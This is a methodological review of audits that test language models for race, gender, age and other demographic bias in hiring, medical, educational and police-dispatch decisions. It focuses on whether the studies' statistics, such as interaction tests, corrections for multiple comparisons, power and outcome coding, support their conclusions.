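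Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can retrieve the résumés closest to a job description. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that these models favored white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most. Keita and colleagues report that the models favored female-associated names in 11.1% of cases. These percentages cannot be added like scores to test for an interaction between race and gender, because they count how often one group came out ahead, and a tiny but consistent gap can put a group ahead in most comparisons. With average scores, if Black applicants and women both scored lower, adding the two effects would put Black women last, so a result with Black men last would suggest an interaction.

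Salinas and colleagues (2024) used 42 prompt templates to ask models for advice about named people. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* summarizes the study as finding that Black women received the least favorable outcomes. Separate race and gender penalties that add together would produce this result, so it is not evidence of an interaction.

Keita and colleagues cite Armstrong and colleagues (2024) for finding stereotype-based biases in résumé scoring. That study used 32 names, which is only four per group when split evenly across four races and two genders. With so few names, quirks of individual names could be mistaken for an interaction between race and gender, no matter how many résumés the study used.

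These audits also used different tasks and models, so they do not contradict one another as directly as their conclusions suggest.

### What changed after GPT-3.5

Gao and colleagues showed 14 models the same job postings and the same pairs of applicants, who differed only in name. At temperature zero, each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone screen. The analysis used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs that received the same answer and checks whether the remaining pairs favor one side more often than expected by chance.

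GPT-3.5, released in 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 Black–white pairs, choosing the white applicant in 953 and the Black applicant in 443. Its callback rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white applicants (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). None of the 13 later models significantly favored white applicants. Nine significantly favored Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of these results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 models.

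Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models with complete results, 10 favored women and 2 showed no significant difference.

Sample size, prompt and test cannot explain this reversal because they were the same for every model. The comparison shows that GPT-3.5 differed from its successors, but is much weaker evidence about 2023 models in general, because GPT-3.5 is the only one in the study.

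The size of a callback gap also depends on how many applicants are close to the cut-off. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favor of Black applicants, 3.01 points, while Gemma 4 31B's was 0.67. But when the two applicants in a pair received different answers, Llama chose the Black applicant about 60% of the time and Gemma about 65%. Llama's gap was larger because it gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, compared with 547 for Gemma.

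Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training. Bone and colleagues test this more directly by comparing each model with its own base version. On average, post-training raised Black applicants' callback rate relative to white applicants' by 1.5 points and women's relative to men's by 1.1 points. The shift for race nearly disappears without two of the ten models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. The base models already favored women, by about 2 points on average. Post-training may explain the reversal in some model families, but these results do not support it as a general explanation.

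The shift against older applicants was more consistent. Eight of the ten models became less favorable to applicants over 40 after post-training, and the average change was 3.6 points. This age bias was the largest bias in these models, and an audit limited to race and gender would have missed it.

### Interactions in an appendix

Gao and colleagues created all four combinations of race and gender but reported only the race and gender gaps separately. Their data could be used to estimate the interaction quite precisely. If the pairs were independent, comparing GPT-3.5's gender gap among Black applicants with its gender gap among white applicants would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.6 percentage points.

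Bone and colleagues estimated interactions, but only in an appendix. Each of their 760 cases contained a vacancy and two applicants, and the model chose one to interview. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal eight combinations of race, gender and age. Every model version judged each combination 20 times, with the applicants in both orders. The researchers treated each set of 20 choices as one observation and clustered standard errors by case, so they did not count repeated runs as independent data.

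The appendix has four interaction terms for each of 20 model versions: race with gender, race with age, gender with age, and all three together. Even if there were no real interactions, about four of the 80 terms would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance.

| Interaction | Significant terms, out of 20 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 11 | 1 |
| Race and age | 3 | 1 |
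| Gender and age | 2 | 1 |
| Race, gender and age | 2 | 1 |

If the standard errors are right, 11 significant race–gender terms are far too many to be due to chance alone. Nine of the 11 are negative, meaning Black women did worse than the separate effects of being Black and being a woman would predict.

The largest interaction was in the base version of Granite 4. Among younger applicants, white women's callback rate was 5 points higher than white men's, while Black women's was about 5 points lower than Black men's. The average effect of gender was zero, so an audit of gender alone would have found no bias. After post-training, the interaction was also zero.

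The terms use 0/1 coding, so Granite's −10 points is the difference between two gender gaps. The coding also means each race–gender term describes younger applicants, because the regression has separate terms for how age changes the pattern.

Bone and colleagues did not correct these tests for multiple comparisons. We can roughly estimate the effect of a correction from the standard errors they publish for the main effects in one model, Olmo 3. These are about 0.4 points, which implies about 1.1 points for a race–gender term. With a Bonferroni correction for 80 tests, an estimate must be at least 3.4 standard errors from zero, or nearly 4 points, to be significant. If the other models' estimates are about as precise, only three terms would clearly pass, all in base models, which employers have little reason to use. The five race–gender terms in post-trained models that were significant without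 correction are between 2 and 4 points, so they should be tested on a fresh sample before anyone relies on them.

The names could also account for some of the interactions. The study has about 500 full names per group, but they combine only 19 first names with 26 surnames. Men and women of the same race share the surnames, so the effect of an odd surname cancels out of the gender gap, while the effect of an odd first name remains. The model also had to answer with the chosen applicant's name, and a base model may favor names that are easier for it to generate, regardless of any hiring bias.

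Bone and colleagues also report how often at least nine of the ten models would reject the same applicant, where rejecting means choosing the applicant less than half the time. For the post-trained models, this rate ranges from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight groups. Age accounts for most of the range, although the abstract calls the rates "intersectional". The rate averages 20.1% for the four older groups and 14.5% for the four younger ones.

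### Ratings, rankings and salaries

*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, tested whether the format of the task changes the result in hiring, lending and medical triage when the model and the applicants stay the same. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Switching between rating applicants one at a time and ranking them against each other changed the results about as much as changing their apparent identity did.

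The strength of the null result also depends on the format. For hiring ratings, the study had 80% power to detect a group difference of 0.064 points (about 0.05 standard deviations). For rankings, the smallest detectable difference was 0.25 positions (about 0.22 standard deviations). The ratings therefore rule out fairly small average gaps, but the main ranking comparison could have missed gaps about four times as large in standard deviations. With the same data, a race–gender interaction would have to be about twice as large as these differences to be detectable.

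Vohra and Ravikiran chose the hiring result for Black applicants as their main outcome before collecting data. A second analysis of the rankings estimated how being Black changed the odds of placing above an otherwise equal applicant. The 95% interval was from 14% lower odds to 22% higher, which includes both no effect and effects large enough that an employer should care about them.

Keita and colleagues had five models estimate a salary, list ten suitable jobs and write a short recommendation from the same résumés. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%, in both the regular recruiter and senior HR expert roles. The job lists tilted only slightly toward managerial work for men. The recommendations described women as warmer and less assertive.

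This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that no model after GPT-3.5 significantly favored men. Model generation probably doesn't explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, and Keita and colleagues found that it estimated $899 more for men on average. A model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest lower pay for them.

The two studies also signaled gender differently. Gao and colleagues changed only names, while Keita and colleagues added titles, pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues gave the male and female versions the same descriptions. Male names, titles and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was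 detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap. The descriptions caused the rest, so the headline figure includes more than the effect of gender.

Men scored higher on average than women in every racial group, so the average gender gap did not reverse between groups, unlike in the base version of Granite 4. The size of the gap may still have differed between groups. An auditor could test this by computing the male–female score difference for each résumé in each racial group and comparing those differences.

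The job advertisement can also affect scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small open models and found that competitive, dominant wording in an advertisement lowered the models' recommendation scores for women, while cooperative wording partly reversed the penalty. Two audits with identical résumés could therefore reach different conclusions because one used sales jobs and the other used care work. Karvonen and Marks (2025), as cited by Keita and colleagues, found that adding realistic context to a hiring prompt produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favor of Black and female candidates.

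Comparisons between models are especially sensitive to test format. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias tests to ten leading models. The tests generally detected bias but produced different rankings of which models were most biased. Age was the only attribute for which the rankings matched more closely than expected by chance, and that match was weak and depended on which models the analysis included. When a hiring test forced models to choose between two candidates, they favored the younger one, but in another forced-choice test they leaned toward older people.

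Bone and colleagues repeated their study with ratings from 1 to 10 instead of choices. Post-training again made the models less favorable to older applicants. But the share of applicants whom nearly all the post-trained models rejected was 47% to 55%, depending on the group, compared with 12% to 22% when the models made choices. The difference between the best- and worst-treated groups changed much less, from 9.5 points to 8.

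### Null results and tests that cannot detect bias

An audit can also find no bias because the model does not evaluate the résumés at all, which Webster calls the "illusion of neutrality". Grok treated every name equally on the finance and HR résumés, but it also rated a restaurant server 92 for a finance director job when the server's résumé mentioned overhearing conversations about working capital. ChatGPT's faster version gave that résumé about 10. Grok's equal ratings are therefore weak evidence of how it would treat applicants if it could tell which ones were qualified.

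*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three recent models, observes that studies rarely confirm that their method can detect bias. One way to confirm this is to add a known bias to the data and check whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for one of their ranking tasks, and Morla and colleagues did it for AgentFairBench. Only four of the 34 results reported for AgentFairBench survived correction for multiple tests. Morla and colleagues say that if a replication found clear gaps in about a third of the cells, they would attribute their own null result to too small a sample rather than to fair models.

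Testing whether an audit can detect interactions requires planting a bias that is itself an interaction, such as a 2-point penalty for Black women only. An analysis that compares only Black with white applicants and women with men might detect two small main effects, but it could not show that only Black women were penalized.

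## Audits of medical, educational and emergency decisions

Audits outside hiring often collect thousands of responses about a small number of cases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* analyzed 58,080 responses about 56 patients. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) collected 432,000 recommendations for 500 patients. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) had models write explanations for 100 student profiles in each of two countries. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtained 19,800 classifications of 15 calls. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) used 8,112 multiple-choice questions.

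| Audit | Independent units | Main comparison | Correction | Interaction between personal attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pain Management* | 56 patient cases | Each group with white men | Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg | Not tested, though the data allow it |
| Omar and colleagues | 500 patient cases | Each label with no label | None described | Not tested |
| Gupta and colleagues | 100 profiles per country | Combinations with single attributes | False discovery rate | Claimed on the single-attribute criterion |
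| Guey and colleagues | 15 calls, ten framings each | Two versions of each call | None described | Attributes never combined |
| Boufaied and colleagues | 8,112 questions | Rates across combined groups | No significance tests | Not tested |

### Pain management

In the pain audit, models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give them opioids. Fifty cases came from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician, and the researchers drafted six more. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, with identity either stated or suggested by a name. The audit covered 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering.

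The main analysis compared each of the other seven groups with white men on the same case and counted each case as one observation. With six cases, a test that randomly reverses the signs of the differences has only 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible patterns, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. With seven comparisons, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.007. That takes at least nine cases, however often each one is repeated, so only the Q-Pain cases could produce a result that remained significant after correction.

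None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Six were significant after Holm's correction, which the researchers applied separately to each set of seven comparisons. In all six, a model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a white man's or offered the Black patient opioids more often. But these six findings come from five sets, and chance alone could produce a false positive in about five of the 102 sets of Q-Pain comparisons. The findings' common direction hints that stating that a patient is Black has a real effect, but this effect needs testing on new cases.

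Any such effect on pain ratings is small. The largest Q-Pain difference was 0.17 points, and equivalence tests showed that every difference was within about a quarter of a point of zero. For opioid decisions, the tests could only limit the differences to within about 16 percentage points of zero. The choice of model mattered far more, since the share of white men given the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

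The researchers did not test for an interaction between race and sex. They reported race gaps averaged over sex and sex gaps averaged over race, and both averages could hide an interaction. The average ratings they published for each name allow a rough check of four models on the six new cases. Gemma 3 12B rated women 0.05 points above men among Black patients and 0.08 points above men among white patients, a difference of differences of −0.03. The corresponding figure is +0.03 for Qwen3 14B and −0.07 for Ministral 3 14B. It is zero for Llama 3.2 3B, but that is uninformative because the model gave all patients the same rating within each case.

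These estimates depend on very few names. Gemma's average rating was 7.67 for Greg Baker and 7.77 for Todd Walsh, the two white men. Leaving out Greg Baker changes Gemma's difference of differences from −0.03 to +0.02.

The Q-Pain responses could provide a much better test because every case appears in all eight versions, so an analyst could compute one difference of differences per case. Judging by the precision of the published comparisons, the smallest interaction this test could detect with 80% power would be about 0.25 points or less in every configuration.

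### Emergency patients with many labels

Omar and colleagues had a language model write 500 emergency cases. Nine other models then answered four questions about each: how urgent it was, what tests to run, where to treat the patient, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment. Each case appeared once without a demographic label and 23 times with one, such as Black, unhoused, bisexual or high-income.

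The analysis used t-tests to compare each label with the unlabeled version. The 23 labels, four questions and nine models allow 828 comparisons, and about 41 would be significant by chance at the 5% level if the tests were accurate. The number of false positives is probably lower, because the tests treat two versions of the same case as unrelated patients and so do not cancel out differences between cases.

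The lack of correction for multiple comparisons matters most for the urgency question. The p-values reported for individual models range from 0.005 to 0.035, but a Bonferroni correction for the 207 urgency comparisons would require p-values below 0.00024. The evidence on mental health assessments is much stronger. Reported increases for unhoused, bisexual and transgender patients in some models ranged from 36% to 73%, all with p-values below 0.001.

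According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the larger version published in 2025 used 1,000 cases in 32 variations, produced more than 1.7 million outputs, and found patterns that persisted after correction for multiple tests. LGBTQIA+ groups received recommendations for mental health assessments six to seven times as often as other groups.

These results are evidence for effects of individual labels, not for interactions, because the 2024 regression has one coefficient for each label. To test whether being Black and being unhoused interact, an auditor would need matched sets of four versions, like the caste–class quartets described earlier.

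### Explanations for students

Gupta and colleagues described Indian students by eight attributes, including caste, income and language of instruction, and American students by seven. Four models, including GPT-4o, chose a difficulty level for each student and wrote explanations of mathematics and science problems. The researchers used three readability formulas to estimate the school grade level of the explanations.

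Income had a significant effect in every model, dataset and country, with effect sizes from 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations, which is good evidence of a main effect. The paper also concludes that disadvantages "compound non-additively", because the gap between the most privileged and most marginalized profiles reached 2.55 grade levels, more than any single attribute would predict.

That is the single-attribute criterion, which additive effects alone can satisfy. If each of the eight Indian attributes lowered the level by 0.32 grades, the total reduction would be about 2.55 grades with no interaction.

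Controlling the false discovery rate limits chance findings, but it does not establish that the attributes interact. The null hypothesis for each difference is that two groups receive equally complex explanations, and rejecting it shows only that the groups differ. Controlling the rate also does not correct p-values calculated as if many explanations for one profile came from different students.

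At the elite Indian Institutes of Technology, students with low incomes or from oppressed castes received explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than those for their privileged peers. This gap alone also does not show an interaction, because an additive model predicts the same gap at every type of college. There would be an interaction only if the gap differed between types of college.

The sample is also too small for a full search for interactions. The Indian attributes have 5,184 possible combinations, and the study used 100 of them. A regression with all the main effects and every two-attribute interaction would need 127 coefficients, more than the number of profiles. An auditor could still test a few interactions chosen in advance, or build a balanced design around two or three attributes.

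The effect of disability nearly doubled when the prompt cast the model as the student instead of the teacher. This is the clearest candidate for an interaction, though it is between a personal attribute and the prompt rather than between two personal attributes. Directly testing the difference between the two effects would show whether the effect of disability depends on the model's role.

### Police dispatch in two languages

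Guey and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 15 emergency calls. In five calls, one version included a sign that someone was Muslim. In another five, the versions differed in a person's gender. In the last five, one version described a suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigned each call one of five priority levels, in English and in Mandarin.

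Testing each model, call and language separately takes 11 × 15 × 2 = 330 tests. If none of the details mattered, about 17 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00015.

The figure of 17 assumes that the 30 answers to each version are independent. But the models ran at temperature zero, and the prompts used only ten pairs of opening and closing phrases, three times each. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, there are only ten independent observations per version, and a test that treats them as 30 would reject more than a quarter of true null hypotheses. The t-tests also ignored that both versions of a call used the same phrases, which makes them reject less often and partly offsets the first error. Averaging the answers for each pair of phrases and comparing the ten matched averages would fix both problems.

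The table shows how much the number of observations matters. It converts published effect sizes into approximate p-values for a call about a man who had followed the caller home. Negative numbers mean that describing the man as Black lowered the call's priority.

| Model and language | Change in priority level | p-value with 30 observations | p-value with 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, English | −1.13 | below 0.0001 | 0.003 |
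| GPT-5.2, English | −0.50 | below 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| MiMo V2 Pro, Mandarin | −0.57 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| MiniMax M2.5, English | −0.53 | 0.005 | 0.12 |

Two of the four results pass the Bonferroni threshold with 30 observations, and none pass with ten. Other effects are too large for this problem to explain. For example, when a man loitered near a monument, signs that he was Muslim lowered the priority Claude assigned by 1.67 levels in English and 2.00 in Mandarin.

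The audit therefore provides evidence that single details affect the priority of particular calls. Its evidence on race in general is weak because it comes from only five calls. Describing the suspect as Black lowered the average priority in the call above but slightly raised it in English for a call about a drunk man harassing people outside a bar.

No call combined two of the attributes, so the data cannot show an interaction between them. The study claims that bias differs between languages, which would be an interaction between an attribute and the language. In the bar call, the effect of race was 0.12 levels in English (p = 0.002) and 0.06 in Mandarin (p = 0.11). The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.05 for the difference between these effects, so the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.3).

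Guey and colleagues also report that the average size of the gender effect, ignoring its direction, was 0.079 levels in English and 0.154 in Mandarin. Such averages exceed zero even when there is no effect, and they grow with noise. If a model's answers had a standard deviation of 0.4 levels and each version had ten independent observations, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.14. Sharing phrases between versions would reduce this figure, but the two languages still need a direct comparison because noise could differ between them. The same problem affects the finding that bias was larger in ambiguous calls (0.207) than in violent incidents in progress (0.015), where the models nearly always gave the same answer and so produced little noise.

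### Questions with more than one possible culprit

Boufaied and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Each item pairs a text about two people with a question, such as who was trying to buy drugs. In half of the items, the text does not contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The questions combined race with either gender or socioeconomic status.

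To measure consistency, the researchers asked 448 of the questions 20 times each. Five models gave their most common answer in 97% to 99.7% of runs on average, but Llama 3 8B did so in 73%.

This variation can be compared with the differences between groups, which the study measured in part with differential fairness. This is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' rates of favorable answers. For questions on race and socioeconomic status that contained the answer, it ranged from 0.36 for Llama 3 (a ratio of about 1.4) to 1.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash (a ratio of about 3.0).

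If those 1,440 questions were divided evenly among 20 groups, variation between runs would give each group's rate for Llama 3 a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That variation alone would typically produce a difference of about 17 points between the highest and lowest rates. Rates of 40% and 57% would give Llama 3's reported ratio, so variation between runs could explain the whole difference. For the other five models, this variation would typically produce a range of 7 points or less, far too little to explain their ratios of 2.2 to 3.0.

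The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. Even with perfectly consistent answers, 20 groups with 72 questions each and a true favorable rate of 50% would have a differential fairness score of about 0.44 by chance. The other five models scored between 0.77 and 1.11, but part of the excess over 0.44 could still come from groups appearing in different questions.

The measure is unreliable when favorable answers are rare, because it becomes infinite if one group receives none and another receives at least one. On race–gender questions whose text didn't contain the answer, Claude always chose "unknown" and got a perfect score of zero, while GPT-4o chose "unknown" almost every time and scored infinity.

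Two other race–gender results are unreliable. For questions that contained the answer, Claude's stereotype score of 0.97 means that 98.5% of its definite answers matched the stereotype. But 90% of its answers were correct, so nearly all the correct answers must have matched the stereotype. A model that read the text accurately would get a similar score. The paper also reports that five of six models were more accurate when the correct answer contradicted the stereotype. But in its results table, those accuracies equal the stereotype scores to two decimal places for all six models, which suggests a copying error.

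The researchers' selection of questions makes interactions harder to find. They kept only questions comparing two people who differed on both attributes, such as a white woman and a Black man. In a balanced two-by-two table, those two groups depart from their additive predictions by the same amount and in the same direction, as do white men and Black women, so the interaction cancels out of either comparison. To detect it, an auditor would also need questions comparing people who differ on only one attribute, such as a Black woman and a Black man.

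### How the type of outcome can create an interaction

A false interaction can appear in yes-or-no decisions when nearly everyone gets the same answer. In nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain, models offered opioids to white men at least 95% of the time. Suppose a model offers them to 95% of white men, 99% of white women and 99% of Black men. The additive prediction for Black women is 103%, so even offering them to every Black woman would count as a negative interaction.

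Ordered ratings can record more differences between answers, but the interaction an auditor finds can depend on how the ratings are coded. Suppose a dispatch model assigns a call the lowest level, which requires no officer. Either of two personal details raises it to the second level, a non-urgent police response, and both together raise it to the third, a more urgent one. If the auditor codes the levels as 1, 2 and 3 and adds the two details' separate effects, there is no interaction. Coding only whether police are sent gives a negative interaction, and coding only whether the call reaches the third level gives a positive one.

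| Outcome recorded | Neither detail | First only | Second only | Both | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority from 1 to 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Any police response | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A more urgent response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 treats every step as equally important. A police department may care much more about whether an officer responds at all than about the other steps, so the auditor should choose the outcome before looking at the answers.

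Scoring free text with software adds another possible source of false interactions. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice on behalf of users described by age, gender and nationality. They crossed all three attributes to create eight identities for each of 30 prompts, and measured the tone of the replies with word lists and VADER, a sentiment program.

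VADER adds up the scores of positive and negative words, then converts the total *x* to *x*/√(*x*² + 15), which keeps the result between −1 and 1. Suppose a reply has a total of 4, and each of two attributes adds positive words worth 4 points. The final scores are 0.72 with neither attribute, 0.90 with either one and 0.95 with both. The attributes' effects on the total add exactly, but the difference of differences in the final score is −0.13.

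Word counts avoid this distortion but can be very coarse. The replies in this study were about 120 to 150 words long, so a single extra "might" adds 0.7 to 0.8 hedging words per 100. The researchers generated only one reply per prompt and identity, so they could not separate the effect of an identity on a particular prompt from random variation in wording. They report that GPT-4 hedged more with younger men, but this alone does not show that age and gender interact. With 30 prompts, a test of that interaction would have 80% power only if the average difference of differences were at least half as large as its standard deviation across prompts.

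Standardizing scores can also create an interaction. Gupta and colleagues divided scores by the standard deviation within each subgroup before calculating their bias measures. If the grade level of explanations varies twice as much in one subgroup as in another, a gap of one grade level will look half as large in the more variable subgroup. Using one standard deviation for all subgroups, or reporting the gap in grade levels, avoids this.
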